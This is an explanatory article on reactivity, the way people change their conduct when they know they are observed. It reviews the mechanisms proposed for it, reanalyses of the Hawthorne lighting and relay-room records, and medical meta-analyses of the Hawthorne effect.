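# How Being Observed or Recorded Changes Human Conduct

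## What it means for observation to change behavior

Reactivity is a change in a person's behavior caused by their awareness that someone is observing, recording or studying them. For example, a driver slows down when they see a speed camera, and a teacher follows the lesson plan more closely when an inspector is in the room. Social scientists have worried about reactivity for more than a century because much of what they know about human conduct comes from people who knew they were being studied.

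The subject has too many names, the best known being the Hawthorne effect, after studies at a Western Electric factory near Chicago in the 1920s and 1930s. People use the term loosely for almost any reaction to research. Jiménez-Buedo (2021), in *Reactivity in social scientific experiments*, complains that writers use it interchangeably with "demand effects", "placebo effects" and "social desirability bias", sometimes meaning the cause of a distortion and sometimes the distortion itself. *Reflexive Measurement* (2022) groups it with leading survey questions and other cases in which measuring something changes it.

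Strictly defined, reactivity is the difference between what a person would do in a particular situation, at a particular moment, if they believed somebody was watching and what they would do if they believed nobody was. The difference may be zero. Because reactivity depends on what the person believes, a dummy camera can produce it, while a well-hidden real camera cannot.

*Reactivity in the human sciences* (Marchionni, Zahle and Godman, 2024) distinguishes this "awareness" conception from a second one, on which reactivity covers any effect of the research that the researcher did not intend. If a researcher feigns enthusiasm so that participants will try hard, and they do, their effort counts as reactivity on the first conception but not on the second, because the researcher intended it. The awareness conception is the useful one for asking how cameras and observers affect people, since it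 includes these effects whether or not anyone intended them.

### Why the unwatched case is hard to see

The definition calls for a comparison that nobody can make directly. Learning what a person does unwatched requires some kind of record. If the person knows about the record, they are no longer unwatched. If they don't, the researcher has to record them secretly, which creates ethical and practical problems. Even with a perfect hidden record, the same person can't be both watched and unwatched at the same moment, so one side of the comparison is always missing.

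Comparing the same people before and after the observer arrives is a weak way to fill that second gap. *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* (Campbell and Stanley, 1963) gives the example of a 1940 classroom study in which students read Nazi propaganda between two attitude tests. Their attitudes changed, but probably not because of the reading, since France fell between the tests. Regression toward the mean is another problem. If a manager puts a camera in the branch with the worst month on record, the next month will probably be better with or without the camera.

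The standard remedy is a randomized trial, which assigns people, work shifts or whole places to conditions by chance. With enough people, the groups start out roughly alike in traits such as diligence and honesty, so researchers can attribute a later difference to the condition. This lets them estimate the average effect of being observed, but not how any one person would have behaved in the other condition. They also still need some record of what the unwatched group did.

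Much of the vocabulary for that problem comes from the psychologist Donald Campbell, whose 1957 article on experimental validity became the basis of his handbook with Stanley. They call a measure "reactive" if the measuring is itself a stimulus to change rather than only a "passive record of behavior". For example, a microphone on the desk may alter how a group talks, and an observer in the classroom may alter how the teacher keeps discipline. They expected stronger reactions to more novel devices, which fits what later researchers call habituation, the fading of reactivity as people get used to the observer.

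A study that Page published in 1958 has been cited as an example of good practice. Seventy-four teachers rolled a specially marked die to decide which pupils would get written comments on their returned exams. Scores on the next scheduled exam showed that the comments had helped. As far as anyone could tell, none of the 2,139 pupils knew about the experiment.

Campbell extended the same concern beyond experiments in *Unobtrusive Measures* (1966), written with Webb, Schwartz and Sechrest. They worried mainly about surveys and interviews, and Araujo and Neijens, in *Unobtrusive Measures for Media Research*, credit them with distinguishing the errors that respondents introduce from those that researchers introduce. Their alternative was to collect evidence without the participant's awareness. Lumen Learning's *Unobtrusive Measurement* lists the four types from the 1981 version of the scheme: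 archival records, physical traces, simple observation, and observation in contrived settings, such as the mock bars in which alcohol researchers watch people drink. Electronics have since made some of this easy. French and Sutton (2011), in *Does measuring people change them?*, describe a study in which sensors at a motorway service station counted how many people entered the toilets and how often the soap dispensers were used.

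Most of these methods remove one audience and leave the others in place. Page's pupils did not know they were in an experiment, but they knew a teacher would mark the exam. Someone at a sink in a motorway service station may have a stranger at the next one. "Unwatched" nearly always means unwatched by the researcher, so comparing watched with unwatched behavior measures the effect of adding one more observer to those already there.

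### Effects that resemble reactivity

An observer's own errors are the easiest to separate from reactivity, since they can appear even when the people being observed haven't changed. Campbell and Stanley called this "instrument decay". A classroom observer gets more skilled with practice, or gets bored. A grader whose standards soften between the first batch of essays and the second will report progress that the pupils didn't make. Shuffling the two batches together and grading them blind fixes this problem, but it can't correct for reactivity, because being observed has changed the essays themselves.

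Extra supervision and feedback are harder to separate from observation, because people who watch usually do other things too. In *Was There a Hawthorne Effect?*, Jones (1992) recounts that workers in the Hawthorne test room also got a new pay scheme and an observer who took over some of the supervisor's duties. *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* (McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne, 2014) excluded the original factory data for similar reasons, along with any study that gave participants feedback. That seems right, but the line between observation and feedback is blurry. One of Campbell and Stanley's examples of a reactive measure is the first weigh-in of a slimming program, which may start people losing weight before any treatment begins. The dieters could be reacting to the staff watching them or to the number on the scale, which is feedback.

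Selection can also make a record misrepresent how people behave, even when being observed changes nobody's behavior. In *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?* (2007), the economists Levitt and List describe sports-card dealers who turned down an invitation to a laboratory experiment and whom List later observed, without their knowledge, at a card show. These dealers treated customers somewhat worse than the dealers who had accepted, though the sample was too small for the difference to be statistically significant. But in a study by Eckel and Grossman, students who were asked to take part during class gave away more money than students who had volunteered, so it isn't safe to assume that volunteers are nicer.

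### Why people might behave differently

Researchers have proposed several mechanisms, which imply different directions of change and different conditions under which the change should disappear.

The simplest explanation is fear of sanction. If it is the only one, people should change their behavior only when the observer can identify them and has some way to sanction them. An anonymous tally should have no effect, and neither should a camera once people learn that nobody views its footage.

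Coworkers can do the punishing as well as bosses. Levitt and List cite a study by Bandiera, Rasul and Barankay of a British fruit farm where pay depended on how each worker did relative to the rest, so a fast picker cost the others money. Workers took this harm into account and picked less when their colleagues could see how much they picked, but not when their colleagues couldn't. Levitt and List conclude that pure altruism can't explain this, which leaves open whether the pickers feared retaliation or just dirty looks.

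People who change their behavior to avoid dirty looks are acting from image concern, which means caring how one's actions will look to others or to oneself. Even a powerless observer can have this effect if the observer can connect the act with the person, and behavior should move toward whatever that observer admires. The classic evidence comes from the dictator game, in which the experimenter gives a player some money and the player decides how much to pass to a stranger who has no say. Hoffman, McCabe, Shachat and Smith found that 22 of 48 players gave away at least $3 of $10 under ordinary conditions, compared with 12 of 77 when even the experimenter couldn't tell who had given what.

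Many trials report results like that as an odds ratio, which is the odds of an outcome in one group divided by the odds in another. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The odds of giving at least $3 were 22 to 26 in the ordinary game and 12 to 65 in the anonymous one, so the odds ratio is about 4.6. The percentages, 46 and 16, differ by a factor of about three. When an outcome is common, an odds ratio makes the difference look larger than the ratio of percentages does, and readers can easily mistake one for the other.

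The size of the Hoffman result is open to doubt. Levitt and List mention two other groups of experimenters whose data point against it. They also cite the economist George Loewenstein's objection that elaborate secrecy may itself lead players to think the experimenter expects them to be selfish. In an experiment by Haley and Fessler that avoids this problem, the share of players who gave anything rose from 55 to 88 percent when a drawing of a pair of eyes appeared on the computer screen. A drawing can't report anyone, so if the result is real, it counts against fear of sanction as the explanation. But the effect is surprisingly large for a drawing, and one experiment is weak evidence for it.

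Loewenstein's objection concerns demand characteristics, the cues from which participants infer what a researcher expects and may then act accordingly. The psychologist Martin Orne, who coined the term, thought the problem unavoidable. As Jiménez-Buedo explains his view, experimental instructions are never complete, so participants fill in the rest by guessing what the experimenter wants. The direction of the effect depends on their guess, and it can worsen performance. In a memory test held in a noisy room, a participant who wants to look clever will concentrate harder, while one who has guessed that the noise is supposed to hurt performance may do worse. Both responses have been called the "Hawthorne effect."

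McCambridge and colleagues say the Hawthorne effect is widely explained as conformity to the researcher's expectations. They report that many of the studies that found an effect fit this explanation, but so do many that found none, and most of the research was not designed to test it. The explanation also doesn't extend to settings such as a shop with a security camera, where shoppers have no researcher's hypothesis to guess.

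Heightened self-awareness requires no audience, or only an imagined one. An observer or a questionnaire turns a person's attention to their own conduct, and they bring it closer to their own standards. Adam Smith's "impartial spectator", an inner judge of one's own conduct, is an early version of this idea. One could distinguish this effect from image concern with a test, because self-awareness should make two people with opposite standards behave less alike under the same observer. The change might also last after the observer leaves. McCambridge and colleagues raise the related possibility that, in studies where patients answered questions about their health, the questions alone may have led some to think about the matter for the first time.

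Unlike the other mechanisms, arousal does not depend on what anyone approves of. In 1965 the psychologist Robert Zajonc reviewed decades of experiments in which an audience sometimes improved people's performance and sometimes worsened it. He proposed that the presence of others strengthens the "dominant response", meaning whatever a person is most likely to do in a given task (Seitchik et al., 2016). This helps on easy or well-practiced tasks, where the most likely response is correct, and hurts on hard or new ones, where it is probably a mistake. *Social enhancement and impairment of performance in the cockroach* extended the idea to insects, which presumably are not concerned with their reputation.

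Later evidence supports the pattern better than it supports the explanation. The Stroop task is a good test because participants must name the ink color of a color word, and the dominant response, reading the word, is wrong. If being observed strengthens dominant responses, the word should interfere more. Garcia-Marques and Fernandes (2024), in *Meta-Analysis of Social Presence Effects on Stroop Task Performance*, pooled 33 studies and found that it interfered less when other people were present. That result fits better with a rival theory of Baron's, summarized in *An EEG-Based Investigation of the Effect of Perceived Observation on Visual Memory*, that an observer narrows a person's attention, which shuts out distractions in a simple task. The pooled effect was stronger with an attentive audience than with an inattentive one, but absent when the audience was there to evaluate, which is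 also hard to explain by image concern. *Peer Presence Effects on Eye Movements and Attentional Performance* lists the mechanism as unsolved, which still seems fair.

### Levitt and List's model

Levitt and List wrote down a simple model of how scrutiny enters a choice. A person *i* picks the action that gives the highest utility, or overall satisfaction:

U*ᵢ*(a, v, n, s) = M*ᵢ*(a, v, n, s) + W*ᵢ*(a, v)

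Here *a* is the action, and *W* is its effect on the person's wealth, which depends on the stakes *v*, the amount of money involved. *M* is the moral cost or benefit of the action. It depends on the stakes too, because a larger sum can do more harm to somebody else. *M* also depends on *n*, the strength of the social norm or law against the action, and *s*, the degree of scrutiny, neither of which affects *W*. More scrutiny raises the moral cost of the same breach of a norm. People often say that scrutiny gives morality more weight, which is a fair summary, although the model has no separate weight for morality and *s* is one of the variables that determine *M*.

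Levitt and List give the example of a traveler tipping in a restaurant that he will never visit again. They leave the form of *M* open, so the numbers here are only an illustration. The bill, *v*, is $40, and the customary tip is a fifth of that, $8. A tip of *a* dollars costs the diner *a* dollars, so *W* = −*a*. If the moral cost of a stingy tip grows with the square of the shortfall and in proportion to both norm and scrutiny, then *M* = −*ns*(8 − *a*)². With *n* set to 1, the best tip is 8 − 1/(2*s*) dollars. The diner leaves $3 when he is alone and *s* is 0.1, and $6 when he is with a client and *s* is 0.25. More scrutiny brings the tip closer to $8 but never past it, and if *s* is below 1/16, he leaves nothing. Levitt's favorite example, in Chicago Booth's *The Science of Economics*, is the church collection, where he would give a little more if the Pope were holding the hat.

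In the model, an audience changes nothing when a choice has no moral side, such as one between a stock fund and a bond fund, because *M* drops out. When morality and money conflict, people should behave better in a laboratory than outside it, and List's study of card dealers fits this prediction. In the laboratory, dealers who received higher offers handed over better cards, though the rules did not require it. At a card show, where they did not know they were being studied, they showed little sign of this unless buyers could verify a card's quality and might buy from them again. This is good evidence that the dealers behaved better in the laboratory than in their ordinary trade, but weaker evidence that scrutiny was the reason, because a card show differs from a laboratory in other ways, and Levitt and List themselves count context among the things that shape behavior.

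The model leaves out some of the mechanisms. A fine is a loss of money and belongs in *W*, but *W* contains no *s*, so the equation can't represent an observer who raises the chance of a fine. It can't represent arousal either. The norm in *n* depends on who is watching. For the fruit pickers, the relevant norm was to slow down, and being watched by a foreman might well have had the opposite effect from being watched by a colleague.

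### When reactivity does harm

Reactivity does not always spoil a study. Jiménez-Buedo calls it benign when it leaves the comparison between groups intact. In a drug trial, for example, participants may take their pills more faithfully because a nurse is counting. If both groups do so equally, the difference between them can still be sound, even though the level of pill-taking is unrealistically high. Reactivity becomes malignant when the groups react differently, because then the researcher can't tell the effect of the treatment from the effect of the study. Marchionni and colleagues report a further defense from Jiménez-Buedo and Guala, that participants who follow norms because the experimenter is there may still reveal something true if they meet the same norms in ordinary life.

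A value learner, an AI system that infers what people want from what they do, has less protection. It takes recorded choices, such as driving, shopping or housework on film, and computes which goals would make them sensible. It usually has no unwatched control group to subtract, so its conclusions depend heavily on whether the recorded level of the behavior is typical. Levitt and List cite an experiment by Benz and Meier in which people who had never given to certain charities gave them 60 percent of their experimental money in the laboratory. A system that learned only from the laboratory record would classify these people as generous donors. The tip presents the same problem, since $6 could come from a diner who cares about waiters or from one who cares about his client's opinion, and the two would want different things from an assistant that books a table for one.

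## Reanalyses of the Hawthorne factory records

The Hawthorne Works, just outside Chicago, made telephone equipment for AT&T and employed about 30,000 people in the 1920s. Its owner, Western Electric, ran a series of experiments there between 1924 and 1933 to find out what makes people work faster. The idea of the Hawthorne effect comes from two of them: a set of factory lighting tests, and a five-year study of women assembling relays, the switches that connected telephone calls. Nobody did a full statistical analysis of the output figures until 1978. Researchers who have done so since then have found little sign of the effect, though they disagree about much else.

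### The lighting tests and the relay room

The lighting tests began in November 1924 because the electrical industry wanted proof that brighter factories were more productive. General Electric contributed $50,000, according to Ergoweb's *Revisiting The Infamous Hawthorne Effect*, and Thomas Edison was honorary chairman of the committee in charge. Charles Snow of MIT ran the tests in three departments, where women wound coils, assembled relays or inspected parts.

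All three departments took part until April 1925, as Levitt and List (2009), in *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?*, describe the schedule. From February 1926 the researchers varied the light in only one department, and in the last phase they moved its workers to a room with blacked-out windows. There they lowered the artificial light in steps from 11.5 foot-candles to 1.4, a level that lasted one day. (A foot-candle is roughly the light that a candle casts on a surface one foot away. The original lamps had given 4.)

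Snow concluded that lighting made no difference to output, and the committee never published a final report. The most famous detail comes from a side experiment that Homer Hibarger, a plant employee, ran with two women in 1927. *Management and the Worker* (1939), the standard account by Roethlisberger and Dickson, reports that the women kept up their pace at 0.06 foot-candles, about the brightness of moonlight. But Geoffroy (2019), in *Is there a Hawthorne effect?*, reproduces a reconstruction by the historian Charles Wrege in which output held steady at 0.08 foot-candles and dropped sharply at 0.06, and the women objected.

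The relay study started in April 1927 and ran for 270 weeks. Five women at a time sat in a separate test room, each assembling relays from about 35 small parts, at roughly a minute per relay. A machine registered every finished relay, and an observer kept a log of what the women said and did. The researchers divided the study into 24 periods. They introduced rest breaks, snacks, shorter days and a five-day week, then removed them all for twelve weeks in period 12. The figures below come from *The Hawthorne Experiments* (Franke and Kaul, 1978), the first full statistical analysis of the relay room.

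| Period | Main change | Hours per week | Relays per woman per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (April 1927) | None; women still in their department | 48.0 | 49.7 |
| 2 | Move to the test room | 48.0 | 49.1 |
| 3 | Pay tied to the output of the five | 48.0 | 51.0 |
| 7 | Two daily breaks, with snacks | 45.7 | 55.9 |
| 8 (January 1928) | Two women replaced; shorter day | 43.2 | 61.9 |
| 11 | Five-day week | 41.7 | 62.8 |
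| 12 | Breaks and short week withdrawn | 48.0 | 60.7 |
| 13 | Breaks restored | 45.7 | 66.5 |
| 16 (April 1930) | Depression under way | 45.7 | 69.7 |
| 23 (February 1932) | Four-day week | 30.3 | 71.5 |

Hourly output rose by about 44 percent over the whole study. The rise was real, and the argument has been about what caused it.

### How the experiments became a general law

The psychologist John French named the effect, in 1950 according to Ergoweb, and made it famous in a 1953 handbook chapter on field experiments. He wrote that careful studies of the relay group had found increases in production "related only to the special social position and social treatment they received." Jones points out that French cited only Roethlisberger and Dickson, whose book contains no statistics beyond simple correlations. French also wrongly described the women's job as wiring relays.

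Textbook writers then dropped the remaining qualifications. Ruch and Zimbardo told students in 1971 that productivity went up no matter what the researchers did. In Blalock and Blalock's 1982 version, the experimenters finally restored the original poor lighting, with no rest pauses or incentive pay, and output kept rising. This version combines the lighting experiment with the relay room experiment. Jones's list of changes in the relay room includes no test of dimmer light, and the group pay that began in the eighth week lasted to the end.

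Period 12 is probably the source of the claim that output rose even when conditions got worse. Weekly output rose about 11 percent when the researchers withdrew the breaks and the short week. But the women were working 48 hours a week instead of fewer than 42, and their hourly output fell from 62.8 relays to 60.7. According to a review by Kompier, cited by Geoffroy, four of the five women slowed down, and the legend came from confusing hourly with weekly figures.

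Textbooks also covered the experiments selectively. Geoffroy describes a survey of 21 organizational psychology textbooks that were selling well in 2003. All covered the lighting tests and thirteen covered the relay room, but none mentioned two follow-up experiments whose results suggested that pay and rest breaks mattered.

Published criticism has done little to weaken belief in the Hawthorne effect. Letrud and Hernes (2019), in *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking*, read 613 articles that cited one of three critiques of the effect. They classed 468 as affirming it and 40 as rejecting it. Of the 140 that cited Jones, 60 cited him as if he supported it. This reflects badly on how carefully researchers read, but precautions against a Hawthorne effect may still be justified, because people may react to being studied in a clinic even if the factory records show no such effect.

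Brannigan and Zwerman (2001) suggest in *The Real "Hawthorne Effect"* that readers treat criticisms of the Hawthorne studies as minor qualifications to the main idea rather than as evidence against it. They think the story lasts because it offers an appealing picture of industry moving from intimidation to humane management.

### What raised output in the relay room

Franke and Kaul borrowed the original documents from the plant in 1976 and 1977 and had them microfilmed. They then used regression, which estimates how much an outcome changes with each of several factors when the others stay fixed, on 23 of the 24 periods. They left out the last because the plant had laid off all five women and put in workers with no experience of relays. Their equation for the group's hourly output was:

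Output = 50.50 + 8.64*D* + 6.18*E* + 0.18*R*

*D* is 0 before management replaced two of the women in January 1928 and 1 afterwards. *E* changes from 0 to 1 when the Depression starts, and *R* is the number of minutes of scheduled rest per day. In April 1930, both *D* and *E* were 1 and the women had 25 minutes of rest, so the equation gives 69.8 relays an hour, compared with the actual figure of 69.7.

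The replacement of the two women accounted for 79 percent of the variation in output between periods, the Depression for another 14 percent and rest time for 4 percent, which left very little for friendly treatment to explain. Franke and Kaul called the replacement variable, *D*, "managerial discipline" and concluded that discipline and the fear of losing a job had made the women work faster.

The close fit is less impressive than it looks. *D* and *E* each switch on once and stay on, so together they make a staircase with two steps, and a staircase fits almost anything that climbs. If output had simply risen by the same amount every period, for reasons unrelated to discipline or the Depression, those two switches would still have accounted for about 90 percent of the variation. Practice is one such reason. Geoffroy reports that Pitcher argued in 1981 for learning as the explanation. (He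 also lists Franke and Kaul among authors who showed that output didn't rise, which their own figures contradict.)

Jones notes that Wardwell in 1979 and Schlaifer in 1980 objected to treating the replacement as a measure of discipline. *D* also reflects differences in the workers' speed, because the newcomers were faster than the women they replaced. When Franke and Kaul analyzed each seat separately, *D* was associated with gains of 10.8 and 13.7 relays an hour in the two seats where workers were replaced, but only 2.7 to 6.6 for the women who stayed. Some of those smaller gains may have come from the example of the two dismissals, or from one of the newcomers, who was supporting her family and pushed the others to work faster because they all shared the bonus.

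Pay is a strong alternative explanation. In the main department, a woman's earnings depended partly on the output of about a hundred people, so working harder barely changed her wage, whereas in the test room her earnings depended on the output of five. A second group of relay assemblers got the new pay system but stayed on the ordinary shop floor, and Franke and Kaul calculate that their output rose by 12.6 percent and fell again when the old system returned. Roethlisberger and Dickson attributed some of this increase to rivalry with the test room group. But two of the original workers and one of the observers said in interviews decades later that money had been the reason.

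The test room also gave the women a running count of their output. Rice's *The Hawthorne defect* describes the findings of the psychologist H. McIlvaine Parsons, who reexamined the records in the early 1970s. Each woman could check her own counter, and the supervisor posted daily totals on the wall. "I'm about 15 relays behind yesterday," one said in April 1929. Parsons thought that the pay and the running count together raised output. The second relay group had the pay without the count, and its output rose once and then stayed level, whereas output in the test room kept climbing.

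Supervision changed too. The observer was friendlier than an ordinary foreman, but he was in the room all the time and reprimanded four of the women for talking. The women also had fewer types of relay to assemble than their colleagues outside. Brannigan and Zwerman object that critics who credit the rise to pay ignore the change in social relations that came with it. They are right that evidence from the relay room alone can't separate the effects of pay and social relations, but this is as much a problem for French's explanation as for the critics'.

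In 1992, Jones tested the textbook claim that any change in an experiment makes people work harder. If the claim is true, output should jump whenever conditions change. He looked for this jump in the 24 weeks when a new period began and, using a broader definition of change, in all 88 weeks when any experimental condition changed.

In the simplest comparison, each of the five core workers assembled slightly fewer relays per hour (0.3 to 1.5 fewer) in the week of a change, narrowly defined, than in the week before. Under the broad definition, the differences were small, with some increases and some decreases. A change could also affect output directly and hide a Hawthorne effect. Losing a rest break, for example, is tiring. Jones therefore ran regressions that controlled for factors such as rest time, the length of the working week, illness and heat waves. In his first model, the only statistically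 significant estimates were negative. In a second model, where each woman's output could depend on her colleagues' output and on her own the week before, he found nothing he regarded as significant. He also checked the following weeks for a delayed response and found only a hint of one, more than 15 weeks after a change and based on a handful of observations.

He found "slender or no evidence" of a Hawthorne effect. This is convincing as a test of the textbook claim but much weaker as a test of reactivity, because the women were under observation both before and after nearly every change.

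### What the lighting records show

Most scholars believed the lighting data no longer existed, until Levitt and List traced records of all three departments to archives in Milwaukee and Boston. The records give daily output, which made it possible to look for an immediate response.

The researchers always introduced lighting changes on a Monday, because staff could alter the lamps while the factory was closed on Sunday. They told the workers about each change. Output rose sharply on those Mondays compared with the Saturday before, which fits the popular account of the experiments. But it rose just as sharply on Mondays when the lighting stayed the same, because output was always very low on Saturdays. According to Wrege, Saturday output was low because the plant used that day for small orders of unusual relays.

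Output was slightly higher in the few days after a lighting change than after an ordinary Monday. This difference disappeared once Levitt and List allowed for weather, holidays, defective parts and the general upward trend in output. When they separated brighter from dimmer light, the only significant result was that output fell on days when the experimenters had turned the artificial light up.

A slower effect is harder to rule out. In the first year, output in all three rooms climbed to about 10 percent above its starting level while the experiments were running, then slipped back when they stopped in April. That year alone looks like a Hawthorne effect, but the declines look seasonal once the second year is included. The researchers experimented in only one room that year. Its output peaked about 20 percent above the starting level, but output also rose substantially in the other two rooms,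 and all three declined together in the summer.

Levitt and List estimated that, after controlling for the trend, the weather and the amount of light, output was 3 to 4 percent higher while experiments were under way than before they began. That figure comes mainly from comparing the first room, where the experiments continued, with the other two, so anything else that raised output in the first room would inflate the estimate.

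Levitt and List then added finer time controls, in effect comparing days in the same room and the same month, and the difference vanished. Output did not jump when the experiments started or drop when they stopped. This is good evidence against a sudden effect, but a comparison within single months would miss an effect if workers took months to respond and months to settle down again. Levitt and List leave the question open.

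Their last test compared the effects of artificial light and daylight, since workers knew that the experimenters controlled only the artificial light. If workers were reacting to the experiment, and not only to how well they could see, their output should have followed artificial light more closely than daylight. It did, but only slightly, with a typical increase in artificial light (one standard deviation) raising output by less than 1 percent. This effect was statistically significant in one of two versions of the analysis, while the effect of daylight was negative and not significant.

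Levitt and List call this evidence circumstantial, and I would consider it weaker still if the estimate were the only evidence, because lamps and windows light a workbench differently and daylight brings heat and glare. A positive effect of artificial light also means that output tended to be lower when the experimenters dimmed the lamps, the reverse of the moonlight story. In the journal version of the paper, Levitt and List (2011) call the remarkable patterns in earlier accounts "entirely fictional" but allow for these subtler ones.

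Izawa, French and Hedge published a separate analysis of Snow's own papers the same year, *Shining New Light on the Hawthorne Illumination Experiments* (2011). (Michael French is not the John French who named the effect.) Snow had judged his results by looking at graphs. Izawa and colleagues extracted the figures from his draft reports and tested each of the three experiments statistically. They found an effect of lighting in the first part of the first experiment, but it did not recur in the second part or in the later experiments. Ergoweb reports that output in the third experiment was higher in dimmer light, though supervision had increased abruptly partway through.

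Izawa and colleagues judged all three experiments "seriously flawed." According to Ergoweb, some lighting levels lasted 24 days and one lasted a single day, the researchers changed the window coverings and lamps during tests, some inspectors had their own lamps, and pay schemes differed between departments. Snow himself believed that extra supervision and the psychological effects of being tested had swamped any effect of lighting in the second experiment. Izawa and colleagues found no significant effect on output in that experiment, and no data on how supervision had changed.

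### The dispute over the lost data

Wrege disputed that Levitt and List had discovered anything. In a comment on Klein's (2009) blog post, *The Hawthorne Effect Revisited*, he wrote that the plant had destroyed its copies of the records in December 1928 but that Snow had kept his own. Wrege found Snow's copies in 1957, described them in a 1986 book that he says its publisher failed to promote, and gave them to Cornell University. He believed Levitt and List had merely come across the microfilm that Franke had made in 1977. Franke and Kaul's article mentions microfilm in a Milwaukee library, so Wrege seems to have been right about part of the find.

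He also complained that Levitt and List had used only the coil winders' records and ignored the relay assemblers', but their paper reports results for three departments. More usefully, he pointed out that output in the relay department had already risen in October and November 1924, before the first lighting test. The company had improved its manufacturing methods that year, and orders had fallen, so the assemblers had fewer types of relay to make. An analyst who assumed the rise began with the tests would attribute the effects of both changes to the experiment.

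Wrege also questioned the later relay study. Its researchers used conversion factors to turn different kinds of relay into standard units, but *Management and the Worker* never explained how. According to Wrege, women in the ordinary department made 54 to 60 relays an hour, before any conversion, during the lighting tests. If the two sets of figures are comparable, the test room's starting rate of about 50 an hour was oddly low, and some of the later increase may have been a return to normal.

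### When the watching itself changed

Almost all of these analyses compare one experimental condition with another among workers whose output the company recorded throughout, rather than comparing watched with unwatched behavior. Jones acknowledges that if the Hawthorne effect means the effect of the whole 270 weeks of special attention, the relay room provides a single data point with no control group.

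The closest thing to a direct comparison comes from the start of the study. Rice reports that the researchers measured the five women's output for two weeks without their knowledge before moving them to the test room. According to Franke and Kaul's figures, output was 49.7 relays an hour in those weeks and 49.1 in the five weeks after the move, when the women knew about the study but their pay had not yet changed. Output therefore did not rise when open observation began. The comparison covers only five people, and the unfamiliar room may have slowed them enough to hide a small effect. A foreman had also supervised them before the move, so even the secret baseline did not measure unobserved work.

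In a second case, by contrast, having the boss nearby may well have made workers work harder. Toward the end of the moonlight experiment, Hibarger moved his office into the middle of the workshop, and Geoffroy gives the output of the two pairs of women as 119.5 and 117 percent of the original level. However, the pairs had just swapped rooms, and their output had already risen before Hibarger moved his office.

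In 1931 the researchers put fourteen men who wired telephone equipment in a room with an observer. Their output did not rise. The men had an informal limit on how much anyone should produce, partly because they expected management to raise the quota if they exceeded it. They kept enforcing this limit in front of the observer. He had instructions not to intervene, so they had more to fear from one another than from him. The same pressure from coworkers slowed the fruit pickers in Bandiera, Rasul and Barankay's study.

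This evidence isn't enough to estimate the size of reactivity, even at Hawthorne, and it can't show that reactivity is absent in the other settings that later trials and reviews have measured. But it makes it very hard to believe that being studied always boosts performance. The women in the relay room may have reacted to the research in a way that someone looking for such a boost would miss. "Give me back the rests," one of them said after the researchers had withdrawn the breaks, "and see how my output goes up." The psychologists Bramel and Friend, whose work Rice describes, think the group slowed down on purpose to get the breaks back. If so, the women understood what the experiment was measuring and used their output to bargain.

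## Randomized experiments and pooled reviews

Later researchers, mostly in medicine, compared people who knew about a study with similar people who didn't, which the Hawthorne researchers had never done. McCambridge and colleagues searched English-language journals for studies that set out to measure a Hawthorne effect on behavior, and found 19. Eight were randomized trials. Of another five, most assigned people to groups less strictly, such as by alternate days. The other six were observational and usually compared health workers before and after they learned they were being studied.

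The results vary widely. Swedish researchers interviewed about 4,700 people before an election and 5,000 after it, and voting records showed that 95 percent of the first group had voted, compared with 93 percent of the second. Another trial found no difference in review quality between 149 academic peer reviewers who knew their work was being studied and 316 who did not. The difference was much larger in an observational study of ten pediatricians, who prescribed antibiotics in 46 percent of viral cases when nobody was recording the visit and in 17 percent when somebody was.

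### Two pooled estimates

Fourteen of the 19 studies had a yes-or-no outcome, such as voting, so McCambridge and colleagues could combine them in a meta-analysis, a weighted average of results from separate studies. They report an overall odds ratio of 1.17, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.06 to 1.30. The interval is the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, so if it includes 1, there may be no effect. The estimate was 1.06 (0.98 to 1.14) for the five trials in the pool and 1.21 (1.03 to 1.41) for the eight studies of people who were under observation or knew about the research.

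Berkhout, Berbra and colleagues put flu vaccination posters in some French doctors' waiting rooms and not in others. Vaccination rose by about 3 percent in both groups, while it fell in the surrounding district. They suspected a Hawthorne effect. In *Defining and evaluating the Hawthorne effect in primary care* (2022), they pooled 15 later studies of primary care, outpatient clinics and healthy people, and found an odds ratio of 1.41 (1.13 to 1.75).

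| Studies pooled | 2014 review | 2022 review |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.17 (14 studies) | 1.41 (15 studies) |
| Randomized trials | 1.06 (5) | 1.08 (6) |
| Designs in between | 1.07 (5) | 1.19 (4) |
| Observational studies | 1.29 (4) | 1.80 (5) |

In both reviews, the effect was statistically significant in the observational studies but not in the trials or the designs in between. Berkhout and colleagues also grouped their studies by quality of evidence. The effect was 1.04 in the eight studies with stronger evidence, which was not significant, and 1.79 in the seven with weaker evidence.

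Suppose half of a doctor's patients would get vaccinated if nobody was studying them. The odds of vaccination are then 1 to 1, and an odds ratio of 1.41 raises them to 1.41 to 1, which is 58.5 percent (1.41 divided by 2.41). If only 10 percent would have been vaccinated, the same odds ratio raises that to 13.5 percent. The odds ratio of 1.08 from the trials would raise 50 percent only to 52 percent.

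The 2014 figures are probably relative risks, meaning one percentage divided by another, although they are called odds ratios in the text. They are labeled relative risks in the chart of results, and the numbers fit that label better. In the Swedish study, the relative risk is 1.02, but the odds ratio is about 1.4. When McCambridge and colleagues removed this study from a group of six about answering questions, the pooled estimate rose from 1.07 to 1.11. This fits a Swedish figure of 1.02 but not 1.4, because removing a figure of 1.4 would have lowered the estimate. If 1.17 is a relative risk, it raises 50 percent to 58.5 percent, so the two reviews' overall results are almost identical for a behavior that half of people engage in.

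### Why weaker designs give larger effects

Without random assignment, the people in a study may differ from the people outside it for reasons unrelated to observation. Berkhout and colleagues give an example from a trial of cervical cancer screening. The organizers repeatedly asked doctors to enroll every eligible patient who was behind on screening, whether or not she wanted a test. Of the 300 women the doctors enrolled, 299 had the test. The doctors had evidently picked patients who were likely to agree, so comparing these women with other patients would suggest that being in a study has a huge effect, even if it changed nobody's mind.

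Regression toward the mean works in the same direction, since people tend to join a trial for neck pain or insomnia when their symptoms are bad. How outcomes are measured can also change when the observer arrives. In the antibiotics study, some data came from direct observation and some from medical records, and McCambridge and colleagues thought this had probably biased the comparison.

Berkhout and colleagues make the problem worse by defining the Hawthorne effect so broadly that it includes selection. Only four of their 15 studies compared people who knew they were being observed with people who didn't know. Others compared patients who agreed to take part with patients who refused, or trial patients with patients outside the trial. Their figure of 1.41 is therefore not a good estimate of reactivity.

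Their figure for trials has a similar weakness. In three of the six, the researchers compared the same patients at enrollment and at randomization some weeks later, which is a before-and-after comparison even though the data came from a randomized trial. A fourth measured the same people repeatedly. Only two compared aware participants with unaware ones.

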